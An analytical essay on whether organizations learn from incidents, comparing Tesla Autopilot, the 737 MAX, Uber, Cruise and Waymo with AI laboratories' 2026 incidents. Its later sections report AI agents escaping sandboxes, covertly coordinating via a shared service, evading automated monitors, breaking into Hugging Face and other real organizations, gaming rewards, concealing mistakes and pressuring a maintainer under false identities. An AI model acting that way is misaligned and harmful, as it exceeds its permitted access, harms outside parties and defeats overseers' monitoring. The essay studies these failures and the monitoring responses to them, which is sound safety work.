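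On 1 March 2019, Jeremy Banner, 50, was driving a Tesla Model 3 at 69 miles per hour in Delray Beach, Florida, when a truck crossed in front of him. He had turned on Autopilot's steering about ten seconds earlier. Neither he nor the car braked, and the trailer sheared off the roof. The car had detected no pressure on the steering wheel for the last 7.7 seconds, which Tesla said was too short to trigger a warning. Tesla also told investigators that the car's cameras had not consistently tracked the truck and its emergency braking was not designed for crossing traffic, according to the Associated Press's *NTSB Blames Drivers, Tesla, Lax Regulations in Florida Crash*.

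The NTSB again blamed both drivers and Autopilot's design. This time it also blamed NHTSA for not making carmakers restrict where their systems could operate.

By 2019, the other five carmakers had answered the 2017 recommendations and described what they were doing, and the NTSB had rated their responses "Open-Acceptable" (Fortune, 2019). That rating means the board found their plans satisfactory, not that they had finished the work. Tesla had still not replied in October 2021, when the NTSB's chair wrote to Musk about it (Krisher, 2021, *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*).

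Tesla knew about the hazard. Its owner's manuals warned drivers to use Autopilot only on highways without cross traffic, and it maintained that drivers had to be ready to take over at any time. The NTSB thought a warning was not enough, because people are poor at supervising a machine that usually works. KQED's *Apple engineer killed in Tesla crash was playing smartphone game, NTSB says* reports that the agency's staff also considered force on the steering wheel a poor measure of attention.

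### The 2023 Autopilot recall

NHTSA opened another investigation in August 2021, after 12 crashes in which Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles. It reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck something in its path, and these crashes killed 14 people, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). Investigators could determine how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver in 109 of the crashes, and in 59 of those it was at least five seconds. The drivers had nonetheless satisfied Tesla's attention checks.

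In one of the fatal crashes, in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Tesla hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. Brown had died in the same kind of crash more than seven years earlier.

NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" because it combined weak attention checks with a system that could do much of the driving. The other carmakers had stronger safeguards, although this does not show that the NTSB's recommendations led to them.

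In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to change their software. The update made warnings larger, increased monitoring just after a driver switched Autopilot on, and suspended Autopilot for a week if a driver was repeatedly inattentive. It also required drivers to pay more attention near traffic controls on ordinary roads. Drivers could still use Autopilot on those roads, so the update fell short of the NTSB's 2017 recommendation.

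The update reached 94% of the two million cars within seven months, according to the July 2024 report in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025), and later reached 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). A factory regulator could not expect physical safeguards, such as new fences, to be installed around that many robots as quickly.

It is less clear whether the update made the cars safer. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a review, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), after finding 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Nine were again frontal collisions. The agency told Tesla in a letter, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), that covering the cabin camera made no difference to when the warnings began in its tests. Drivers also had to opt in to one part of the remedy and could switch that part off while driving.

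Twenty crashes do not prove that the recall failed, because the crash rate also depends on the miles driven. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update, which would allow a proper comparison, but the agency does not appear to have announced a result.

Tesla discontinued Autopilot in January 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Avoids California Sales Halt Over Autopilot Marketing* (2026). California had threatened to suspend the company's sales over how it advertised its driver-assistance systems, and that threat may have prompted a change that the NTSB's letters had not. Tesla also had a commercial reason to move customers to Full Self-Driving, a more expensive system that likewise needs constant supervision.

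NHTSA does not always insist on a recall. It investigated a feature that lets owners move their Teslas around car parks by phone, and found about 100 crashes but no injuries, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). The agency accepted six software updates as an adequate remedy and closed the case (Electrek, *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents*; CBT News, *NHTSA closes probe into Tesla Actually Smart Summon*).

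### The federal order to report crashes

Of the 956 crashes that NHTSA reviewed in the Autopilot investigation, 510 came from reports that companies had to file. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) created this duty in June 2021. It covers driver assistance, which a person must supervise, and automated driving systems, which drive without one. A company named in the order must report certain crashes if its system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The duty applies as soon as the company hears of the crash from any source, including the news, even if it has not verified the facts.

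NHTSA amended the order in April 2025, and the changes took effect on 16 June. Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes, up from one in the original order. For driver assistance, these are crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involve a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. A driver-assistance crash is no longer reportable just because a vehicle needed a tow truck, but an automated-vehicle crash still is. Companies report minor automated-vehicle crashes monthly, and only if the damage exceeds the threshold described earlier or certain circumstances apply, such as the automated vehicle having hit something.

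NHTSA had evidence for loosening its rules, although such a change can also be a sign that a regulator is growing used to a danger. After reading thousands of reports, the agency concluded that minor collisions were less likely to produce information it could act on. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA also turned down requests to collect reports of near misses because of the burden on companies. This leaves a large gap, because the order does not require a company to report a robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus while children are crossing but hits nobody.

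The crash reports helped lead to the Autopilot recall, but it might have happened without them. NHTSA had opened its investigation because of the emergency-vehicle crashes, and its separate analysis of 446 crashes from 2018 to 2022 led to similar conclusions. The 510 reports showed that the problem was continuing.

Full Self-Driving is a stronger example. NHTSA began investigating how the system performs in glare, fog and dust after four crashes reported under the order. Tesla did not report a fatal one, which happened on 28 November 2023, until 27 June 2024. The next day, Tesla started work on an update to the software that detects poor camera visibility, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Preparing the report may have prompted the work, or Tesla may have done both because it had just recognized the problem.

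Tesla later estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents under investigation. NHTSA moved the case to a more advanced stage in March 2026 and was still requesting information in July (NHTSA, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The agency also thinks limitations in Tesla's data may have caused the company to report too few of these crashes. Reports can evidently start an investigation and perhaps a software fix, but this investigation was still unfinished more than two and a half years after the fatal crash.

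### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, had better information about the Boeing 737 MAX after its first crash than NHTSA had about Autopilot after Brown's crash. The FAA had flight data, a known technical cause and its own estimate of how many more crashes to expect.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS adjusted the tail to push the nose down. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and it could act again after the pilots countered it. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

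On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, helped the crew identify the problem, and they switched off the electric tail adjustment. The flight landed safely. The next day another crew took off in the same aircraft, lost control and crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November, and the FAA made its instructions mandatory the following day. Pilots facing the problem were to follow an existing emergency procedure, which included cutting power to the tail adjustment. The bulletin did not mention MCAS by name, though Boeing described the software to airlines a few days later. Meanwhile, Boeing worked on a permanent fix.

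The FAA also estimated that leaving the software unchanged would lead to about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It still let the aircraft fly, because it expected the bulletin to control the risk until the new software was ready. The estimate became public at a congressional hearing in December 2019.

Some arithmetic shows how a risk that was intolerable over decades could seem acceptable for a few months. Suppose that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft, each flying for 30 years, and that about 300 were flying in the 132 days between the two crashes. (These are round numbers for illustration.) Then

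15 crashes / (4,800 × 30) = 1 crash per 9,600 aircraft-years

300 × 132 / 365 = 108 aircraft-years

108 / 9,600 = about 1%

On these assumptions, the chance of another crash before the end of those 132 days was about 1%. But the FAA's estimate assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly. By then, MCAS was known to have misfired on two flights, one of which had crashed. If the assumption had been right, the chance of at least one of two crews failing to respond correctly would have been about 2%. Two flights are too few to establish the true rate, and the crews had not yet seen the bulletin, but the crash was still a reason to doubt that pilots could be relied on as the main safeguard.

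On 10 March 2019, MCAS misfired on an Ethiopian Airlines flight shortly after take-off. According to Ethiopian investigators, the pilots cut power to the tail's electric trim as the bulletin instructed, but they could not move the tail back by hand. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board. American investigators thought the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to the crew's mistakes, including flying too fast. Whatever part those mistakes played, the procedure was much harder to carry out in a diving aircraft than its written instructions suggested.

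Boeing had a financial reason to prefer a bulletin to simulator training. It had sold the 737 MAX partly on the promise that pilots of older 737s would not need this expensive training, and had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed it. This incentive does not show that Boeing's engineers thought the aircraft unsafe.

China grounded the 737 MAX the day after the second crash. The United States followed on 13 March, after most other countries. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020. The revised MCAS compares two sensors, acts only once each time they indicate a problem, and can no longer overpower the pilots. The FAA also required simulator training.

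Boeing and the FAA acted within ten days of the first crash, but their initial remedy relied on pilots to respond to a fault that Boeing could remove from the software. Many factories respond similarly to robot deaths, retraining workers before they change the machine.

### Uber's fatal test drive

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also set the car's built-in emergency braking to turn off whenever Uber's own system was driving. The safety operator behind the wheel was watching a television show on her phone.

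Five days before the crash, Uber manager Robbie Miller told executives in an email that test cars were being damaged nearly every other day, The Information later reported. He also objected to operators' behaviour behind the wheel. Several months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there a week later. When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh nine months later, it had two operators in each car, monitored their attention, and had turned the car's built-in emergency braking back on. It had also changed how its software dealt with pedestrians outside crosswalks. These changes addressed the software, the operator and the company's supervision, so safety no longer depended on one person paying attention.

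Uber's self-driving cars killed no one else before the company sold the business in early 2021, but this is weak evidence of safety because they drove far fewer miles after the crash. The NTSB had asked Uber to complete a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing risks. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists that recommendation as closed in April 2024, more than three years after the sale. It lists no closing date for the board's 2019 recommendation that NHTSA require safety assessments before self-driving tests.

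### Cruise left out the worst part

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi ran her over and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise told regulators about the collision but did not clearly tell them about the dragging. Lawyers whom Cruise hired to investigate found that employees had played officials a video of the whole event, sometimes over a poor internet connection, without explaining what it showed. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. Cruise's first two written reports under the federal order also left out the dragging.

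California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October, citing safety and the company's failure to disclose what had happened. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision, and its chief executive resigned. It later agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete reports, and to pay $500,000 to settle a federal criminal charge of filing a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

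Cruise changed its software within about five weeks, far sooner than Tesla's recall. But it never resumed a driverless service for the public, so nobody could observe whether the fix worked in normal use. The case is stronger evidence that regulators can punish a misleading account than that punishment makes robotaxis safer. Other companies may have learned to report more fully, or to be more careful about what they put in writing.

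### Waymo's recalls and freeway pauses

Two crashes involving Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, show how cars that share software can repeat an accident until someone corrects the program. On 11 December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an angle. Minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same truck. The software in both cars had misjudged where the truck would go, and nobody had changed it between the crashes.

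Waymo started installing a fix nine days later and finished by 12 January 2024. It recalled the old software in February, when all 444 cars already had the new version. Waymo's recalls often publicly record repairs it has already made. After some of its cars hit gates and chains, it updated the fleet by the end of 2024 and issued the recall in May 2025.

Waymo's school-bus recall has gone less well. The company finished a software update in November 2025, after its cars had repeatedly passed buses stopped for children. A year later, NHTSA began to review whether the fix worked, in a case covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents happened after the update, according to CBT News, so the update did not remove the fault. A rising count would not prove it useless, though, because Waymo now drives more miles and its cars may meet far more buses.

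In July 2026 the head of NHTSA said self-driving companies had to address a "clear pattern" of interfering with emergency vehicles, as reported in Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a closed construction area, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, Fortune reported that month in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. The company says its cars hit nothing and nobody was hurt. By the end of the month it had issued two more recalls, one still without a fix, according to Carscoops in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

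These problems coexist with a good crash record. Fortune also reported Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, in which its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers. That is a large difference, although Waymo chose the human benchmark itself. The distance is still too short for a firm comparison of deaths, because human drivers would have had only about three over that distance at the US average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles.

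The comparison also does not show whether Waymo learns from its incidents, because a company could start out safer than human drivers and never improve. A better test would compare Waymo's injury rate from year to year on similar roads. California's freeway ban matters because the state acted on near misses, before anyone had died.

### Did shared software and the power to halt a fleet speed up correction?

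The table gives the time from the first serious event in each case to a halt or a fix.

| Case | Time to a halt or fix | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autopilot | Seven years and seven months from Brown's death to the recall | At least 20 crashes in updated cars; effect on the crash rate unknown |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Four and a half months to the US grounding; two years to approved software | The second crash came before the grounding |
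| Uber | Testing stopped almost at once; it resumed with changes after nine months | No second death before Uber sold the business |
| Cruise | 22 days to the permit suspension; about five weeks to the recall | The public driverless service never resumed |
| Waymo, towed truck | About a month for the whole fleet | No similar crash widely reported |
| Waymo, school buses | Update completed in November 2025 | Most incidents under NHTSA's review came after the update |

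Software updates clearly speed up the delivery of a fix, but they do much less to speed up the decision to make one. Tesla updated 94% of its recalled cars in about seven months, but the recall came more than seven years after Brown's death. The 737 MAX fix took longer to reach aircraft because regulators had to approve it and airlines had to train pilots, which is a reasonable delay for checking software that can crash an airliner.

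Regulators investigate more slowly than carmakers update software. NHTSA opened an inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas in 2022 and closed it in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). A carmaker can replace its software many times in four years, so by the time an investigation ends, hardly anyone may still be using the version it examined.

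Authorities with the power to halt a fleet did not always use it. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX but issued a bulletin instead. NHTSA never took Autopilot off the road. California acted quickly against Cruise and Waymo, whose cars needed a state permit to keep operating. The permit requirement made a halt easier because the state could suspend a permit without first proving a defect in every car.

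Who was responsible for operating the vehicle may explain as much as either difference. Tesla could point to inattentive drivers, and Boeing could tell pilots to follow a procedure, but Waymo had no driver to blame when its cars hit a towed truck. Factories are more like Tesla and Boeing, since a manager can almost always find something the worker should have done differently. Uber fits this explanation less well, because it changed its system even though it could have blamed its operator, who had been watching television. The robotaxi companies also owned small fleets that they could update or withdraw themselves, so these few cases cannot separate the effect of responsibility from that of easier repairs.

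A software update also reaches only one company's vehicles. In September 2026, NHTSA began investigating openpilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). NHTSA had opened its investigation of Teslas hitting stopped emergency vehicles five years earlier. A rule that applied to every manufacturer could require a safeguard before a company had its own crashes. In July 2026, the federal government was developing rules for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road (Claims Journal, 2026, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*). Those rules may not cover driver-assistance systems such as openpilot, because these systems leave a person responsible for the driving.

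## AI laboratories in 2026: what changed after each incident

AI laboratories run most of their models on computers they control, so they can stop a dangerous one without having to recall it. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, more than six weeks after an OpenAI team first saw agents go online without permission. OpenAI's own reports contain some evidence that staff noticed smaller escapes and let them continue, as normalization of deviance would predict. Anthropic, Meta and Google then disclosed intrusions by their own models, so we can also ask whether one laboratory's accident changed what the others did.

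### The warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI tests how well its models can hack so that it knows what safeguards they need. In one test, ExploitGym, an agent must find and use a software flaw. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, without internet access. It had turned off some safeguards that customers' versions have, to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report describe what went wrong.

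On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note in a shared software service, asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found the note and began to leave their own, turning the service into an unapproved message board. By 26 May, agents had also used the service to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access.

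If OpenAI was learning from such signs rather than growing used to them, we would expect someone to have closed the channel and looked for the same behaviour in other tests, instead of treating the sighting as a familiar quirk of training. It is unclear what the team did. Agents were still using the channel a month later, and the people who led the response to the next emergency did not grasp its significance, which fits what Vaughan calls structural secrecy.

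A second warning came on 27 June, when a security tool detected suspicious scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

This is the strongest evidence of normalization in the case, because people saw the behaviour, understood roughly what it was and let it continue. It is not conclusive, because the staff may never have heard about the sighting in May, and a hacking test can be expected to set off security alarms even when nothing is wrong. They may have stopped taking such alarms seriously, or they may have misjudged only this one.

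Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy activity knocked out the shared service. The next day, responders found evidence of a break-in at administrator level. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and later rebuilt the service. On 6 July, they reported a flaw to the service's developer. Tests resumed on 7 July.

A learning organization would have taken all of these steps, except perhaps restarting so soon. The responders fixed the flaw they had found but not the behaviour behind it, because their leaders did not know how important the message board was. On-call staff had linked the board to a network alert only eight days earlier. On 8 July, agents reached the internet again and rebuilt the board by a different method. Normalization predicts that a pattern will recur with small variations, but here it recurred after one day and nobody at OpenAI noticed.

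Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. After an alert on 19 July, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

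OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the blog post published the same day that they "should have" triggered one.

Two independent AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed the agents' behaviour. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they counted 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, so the account of what staff knew in May, on 27 June and on 5 July comes from OpenAI alone. Those earlier dates matter most for judging whether OpenAI was learning or normalizing deviance.

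The reviewers also found that the agents tried harder to avoid automated checks than to avoid people, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Someone reading the agents' logs might therefore have caught them.

Two factors made the behaviour more likely. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22%) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Training had also sometimes rewarded agents for getting answers by exploiting their surroundings, which reinforced the habit much as success reinforces a bad routine in an organization.

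### An earlier repair that did not spread

OpenAI had recently handled a similar problem much better. During limited internal use, a model built for long tasks spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to post a result on a public website, although its instructions were to post only on the company's internal chat. OpenAI paused access to the model, turned its failures into new tests and added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions.

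OpenAI then replayed some situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. The company restored limited access and saw no serious evasion in the following weeks, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

This comes close to organizational learning as defined here, although the evidence comes from OpenAI itself. But OpenAI did not apply the lesson to its cybersecurity tests, where it was not running its monitors of agents' reasoning. It published this account on 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in.

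### What OpenAI changed

The table separates what OpenAI said it had done by late August from what it was still preparing. "Weights" are the numbers that make up a trained model, and reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for successful attempts.

| Change | OpenAI's account | Evidence from others |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine of the main model involved | Locked the weights by 23 July; stopped training and using the model on 25 July; shut down one more related version on 29 July | None widely known |
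| Training pause | Paused reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release for two weeks; kept its largest planned run on hold | A White House official said OpenAI had told the government it would delay its Astra model |
| Wider monitoring | Required it for all reinforcement learning and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | METR and Redwood Research's review covers only 7–13 July, before the change |
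| Pausing after serious alerts | Told responders to pause unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false | None widely known |
| Central incident response | Was still writing rules on when to escalate and who decides | None widely known |
| Faster shutdown of tests | Was still developing the tools | None widely known |

The technical report lists several unfinished items under "Changes made", so a reader could easily mistake promises for corrective actions already taken. The White House official's statement in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) is about the release, so it does not confirm the training pause.

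OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. A fairer test would use an incident that the monitors' designers had never seen.

The 30-minute rule is the most promising change because responders now need a reason to let a run continue. On 27 June, they let one continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule reverses the burden of proof that NASA's managers had placed on engineers who wanted to delay a launch.

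However, monitoring takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts it at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored. This makes monitoring an obvious thing for a company under pressure to cut after a year with few incidents.

It is also hard to say how much of this was a response to the Hugging Face breach. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra might be capable of critical cyberattacks, a level at which its policy required a pause. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the incident (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). OpenAI also faced growing legal pressure. Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena in the week it published the technical report (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

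Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. It also reports that OpenAI's head of ethics, its head of safety systems and two other people who had led safety or alignment work had recently left. Barkett and colleagues are right to treat such departures as ambiguous, but a company that loses the people who handled an incident can lose what they learned from it.

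### Four laboratories and one contractor

Within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, on 23 July, Anthropic stopped running new cybersecurity tests and began searching the records of its previous ones. By the next day it had found three intrusions. It contacted the victims on 27 July and told the public on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two victims it could initially reach had not noticed the intrusions.

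All three intrusions involved a test environment belonging to the contractor Irregular. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left an internet connection open. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the open connection. It accepts that either company could have caught the problem by checking the connection beforehand or watching the tests as they ran.

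The models treated real organizations as part of the exercise and attacked them. Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company after recognizing that it was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

Meta's incident also began with a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to a Meta statement in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). A letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) dates Meta's disclosure to 5 August. Fortune (2026) reports that The Information broke the story on 6 August and that Meta then confirmed it. Irregular said the cause was the issue Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier.

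Google took longer to tell the public. In May, its Gemini model broke into three companies during a test run by Irregular. Google learned of this at the end of July but decided it did not have to disclose it publicly, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It confirmed the intrusions on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, noted that Google had been one of the few laboratories without a disclosed security lapse. For the last seven weeks before the confirmation, Google kept that record because it had decided not to disclose the intrusions.

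OpenAI also had an incident at Irregular, which ComplexDiscovery distinguishes from the Hugging Face case. Irregular replied that the problem was not a sandbox escape and that it had no "current open issues", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

Information therefore passed quickly between companies. Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July, and Google heard about its own case within days. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the first disclosure led to the second. Anthropic could search 141,006 test runs in two days, whereas factory managers who hear of a robot death elsewhere rarely have records that would show whether the same thing nearly happened at their own plant.

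Nobody seems to have known about the open connection, so the connection itself does not look like normalization. But someone could have found it in January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 carried out an intrusion during a test built by the same contractor. Anthropic discovered this fourth intrusion only later. If either company had noticed it at the time, they might have prevented the intrusions in April and May.

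### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic described its incidents mainly as an operational failure, because its models had false information about where they were. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two problems with the models themselves. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that its targets were real. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. Revising a first explanation is one of the better signs that an organization is learning, especially when the first explanation put less blame on its product.

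A British test supports the revised explanation, because an accidentally open connection cannot explain its results. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested agents that it had deliberately given internet access. It recorded 19 unauthorized actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models, according to ComplexDiscovery. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm.

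Anthropic's corrective actions match the causes it identified. It built a system that blocks a model's attempt to leave a test before the action runs. It also asked outside testers to verify that the sandbox is closed before every test, confirm that each task is solvable, and tell the model what it must not do. An instruction such as "you should not access the internet" still works if the connection is open, when the statement "you do not have internet access" would be false. Anthropic resumed outside testing with these practices in place, but it is not yet publicly known whether testers follow them.

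Anthropic had also acted on milder signs of trouble before it knew of any intrusion. In February, it discarded three days of training after a model began gaming its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. But human reviewers had dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed tasks in use longer. OpenAI's 30-minute rule could fail in the same way, because declaring an alert false is the quickest way to keep a test running.

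### What OpenAI found when it kept looking

On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from October 2025. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that concealed mistakes, looked for leaked credentials and uploaded files to public websites without asking the user. In one case, models in separate training tasks used a shared service as a message board. OpenAI also introduced a procedure that lets any employee flag an incident and sets deadlines for disclosing it.

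The uploads in October 2025 and January 2026 may have been precursors of the Hugging Face incident, since models had sent data outside without permission. They would be strong evidence of normalization if OpenAI knew about them at the time and did nothing, but would show poor monitoring if it found them only after July. It is unclear from the published accounts when OpenAI learned of them.

The same uncertainty applies to Australia's complaint. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained access to a government website with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system, including aggregate figures on health spending. The government said no personal information was involved. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public in the second half of September, after speaking to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He said OpenAI had taken too long to disclose it, according to ABC News'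 *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026).

The date falls between the two warnings that OpenAI's staff saw in May and June. Stopping the tests after the first warning might have prevented the access, if the agent came from the same research. The notice may have been late because OpenAI was slow to discover the access or because it was slow to disclose it. That depends on when OpenAI learned of the access, which has not been widely reported.

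Outsiders found some of the later cases. In late September, OpenAI said its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with US government websites but had not compromised them. On the same day, the research laboratory Transluce said agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department site. OpenAI was evidently either missing some cases in its own searches or not disclosing all the cases it found.

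### Pauses and delays

The day after OpenAI disclosed the contacts with government websites, it paused training of its most advanced models. This pause was separate from the two-week pause in the summer. OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns about unauthorized behaviour. By December, a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was publicly available.

Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks in the summer. It reported that most of its reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, but that some high-risk training tasks were still awaiting manual review.

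These decisions cost money and gave competitors time, so they are more convincing than a promise to do better. They are evidence against the view that laboratories always give in to production pressure. But a pause only creates time for safety work, and OpenAI's summer pause lasted just two weeks.

### Did safety policies follow evidence or competition?

On Barkett and colleagues' test, the policy revisions of 2025 and 2026 give a mixed answer.

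In April 2025, OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework, which sets the safeguards it requires at different levels of danger. The new version let it relax those requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the danger. That September, Google DeepMind added to its own framework the risk of models that manipulate people. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, Axios reports. Anthropic's argument for the change concerned what would happen if one developer paused alone.

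The changes at OpenAI and Anthropic look like normalization on this test, because both companies justified loosening a commitment by pointing to rivals rather than to evidence that the danger was smaller. A reasonable defence is that a careful company that pauses may only give its lead to a careless one, and that withdrawing a promise openly is better than breaking it. But every competitor can use the same defence, and no company would pause if they all did.

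The stricter rules of August 2026 followed safety information, as one would expect if the laboratories were learning. Most were operating rules, which a company can drop with less publicity than a published framework. OpenAI said on 18 August that it would also revise its framework.

The companies also did not act exactly as their policies required. Anthropic paused some of its training in the summer, months after withdrawing its commitment to pause. OpenAI's framework called for a pause once a model reached the critical level. OpenAI paused much of its work on Astra but continued the parts that met its new security requirements. A test based only on policy documents would miss both decisions. Policy revisions are also too few to show a statistical pattern.

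### More failures or better looking?

The laboratories disclosed far more incidents in the three months after Hugging Face than before it. The dates help to explain why.

| Incident | When it happened | When the laboratory found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, six further incidents | From October 2025 | Not reported | 16 September |
| Anthropic, fourth intrusion | January 2026 | August | September |
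| Anthropic, first three intrusions | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| Google | May | End of July | 18 September |
| OpenAI, Medicare website | 18 June | Not reported | Second half of September |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| UK AI Security Institute's test | July | Not reported | 4 August |
| Meta | Not reported | Not reported | 5 or 6 August |

Several of the incidents disclosed after the Hugging Face incident had happened before it, so the rise in disclosures at least partly reflects more searching. Anthropic found its fourth intrusion only after scanning about 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

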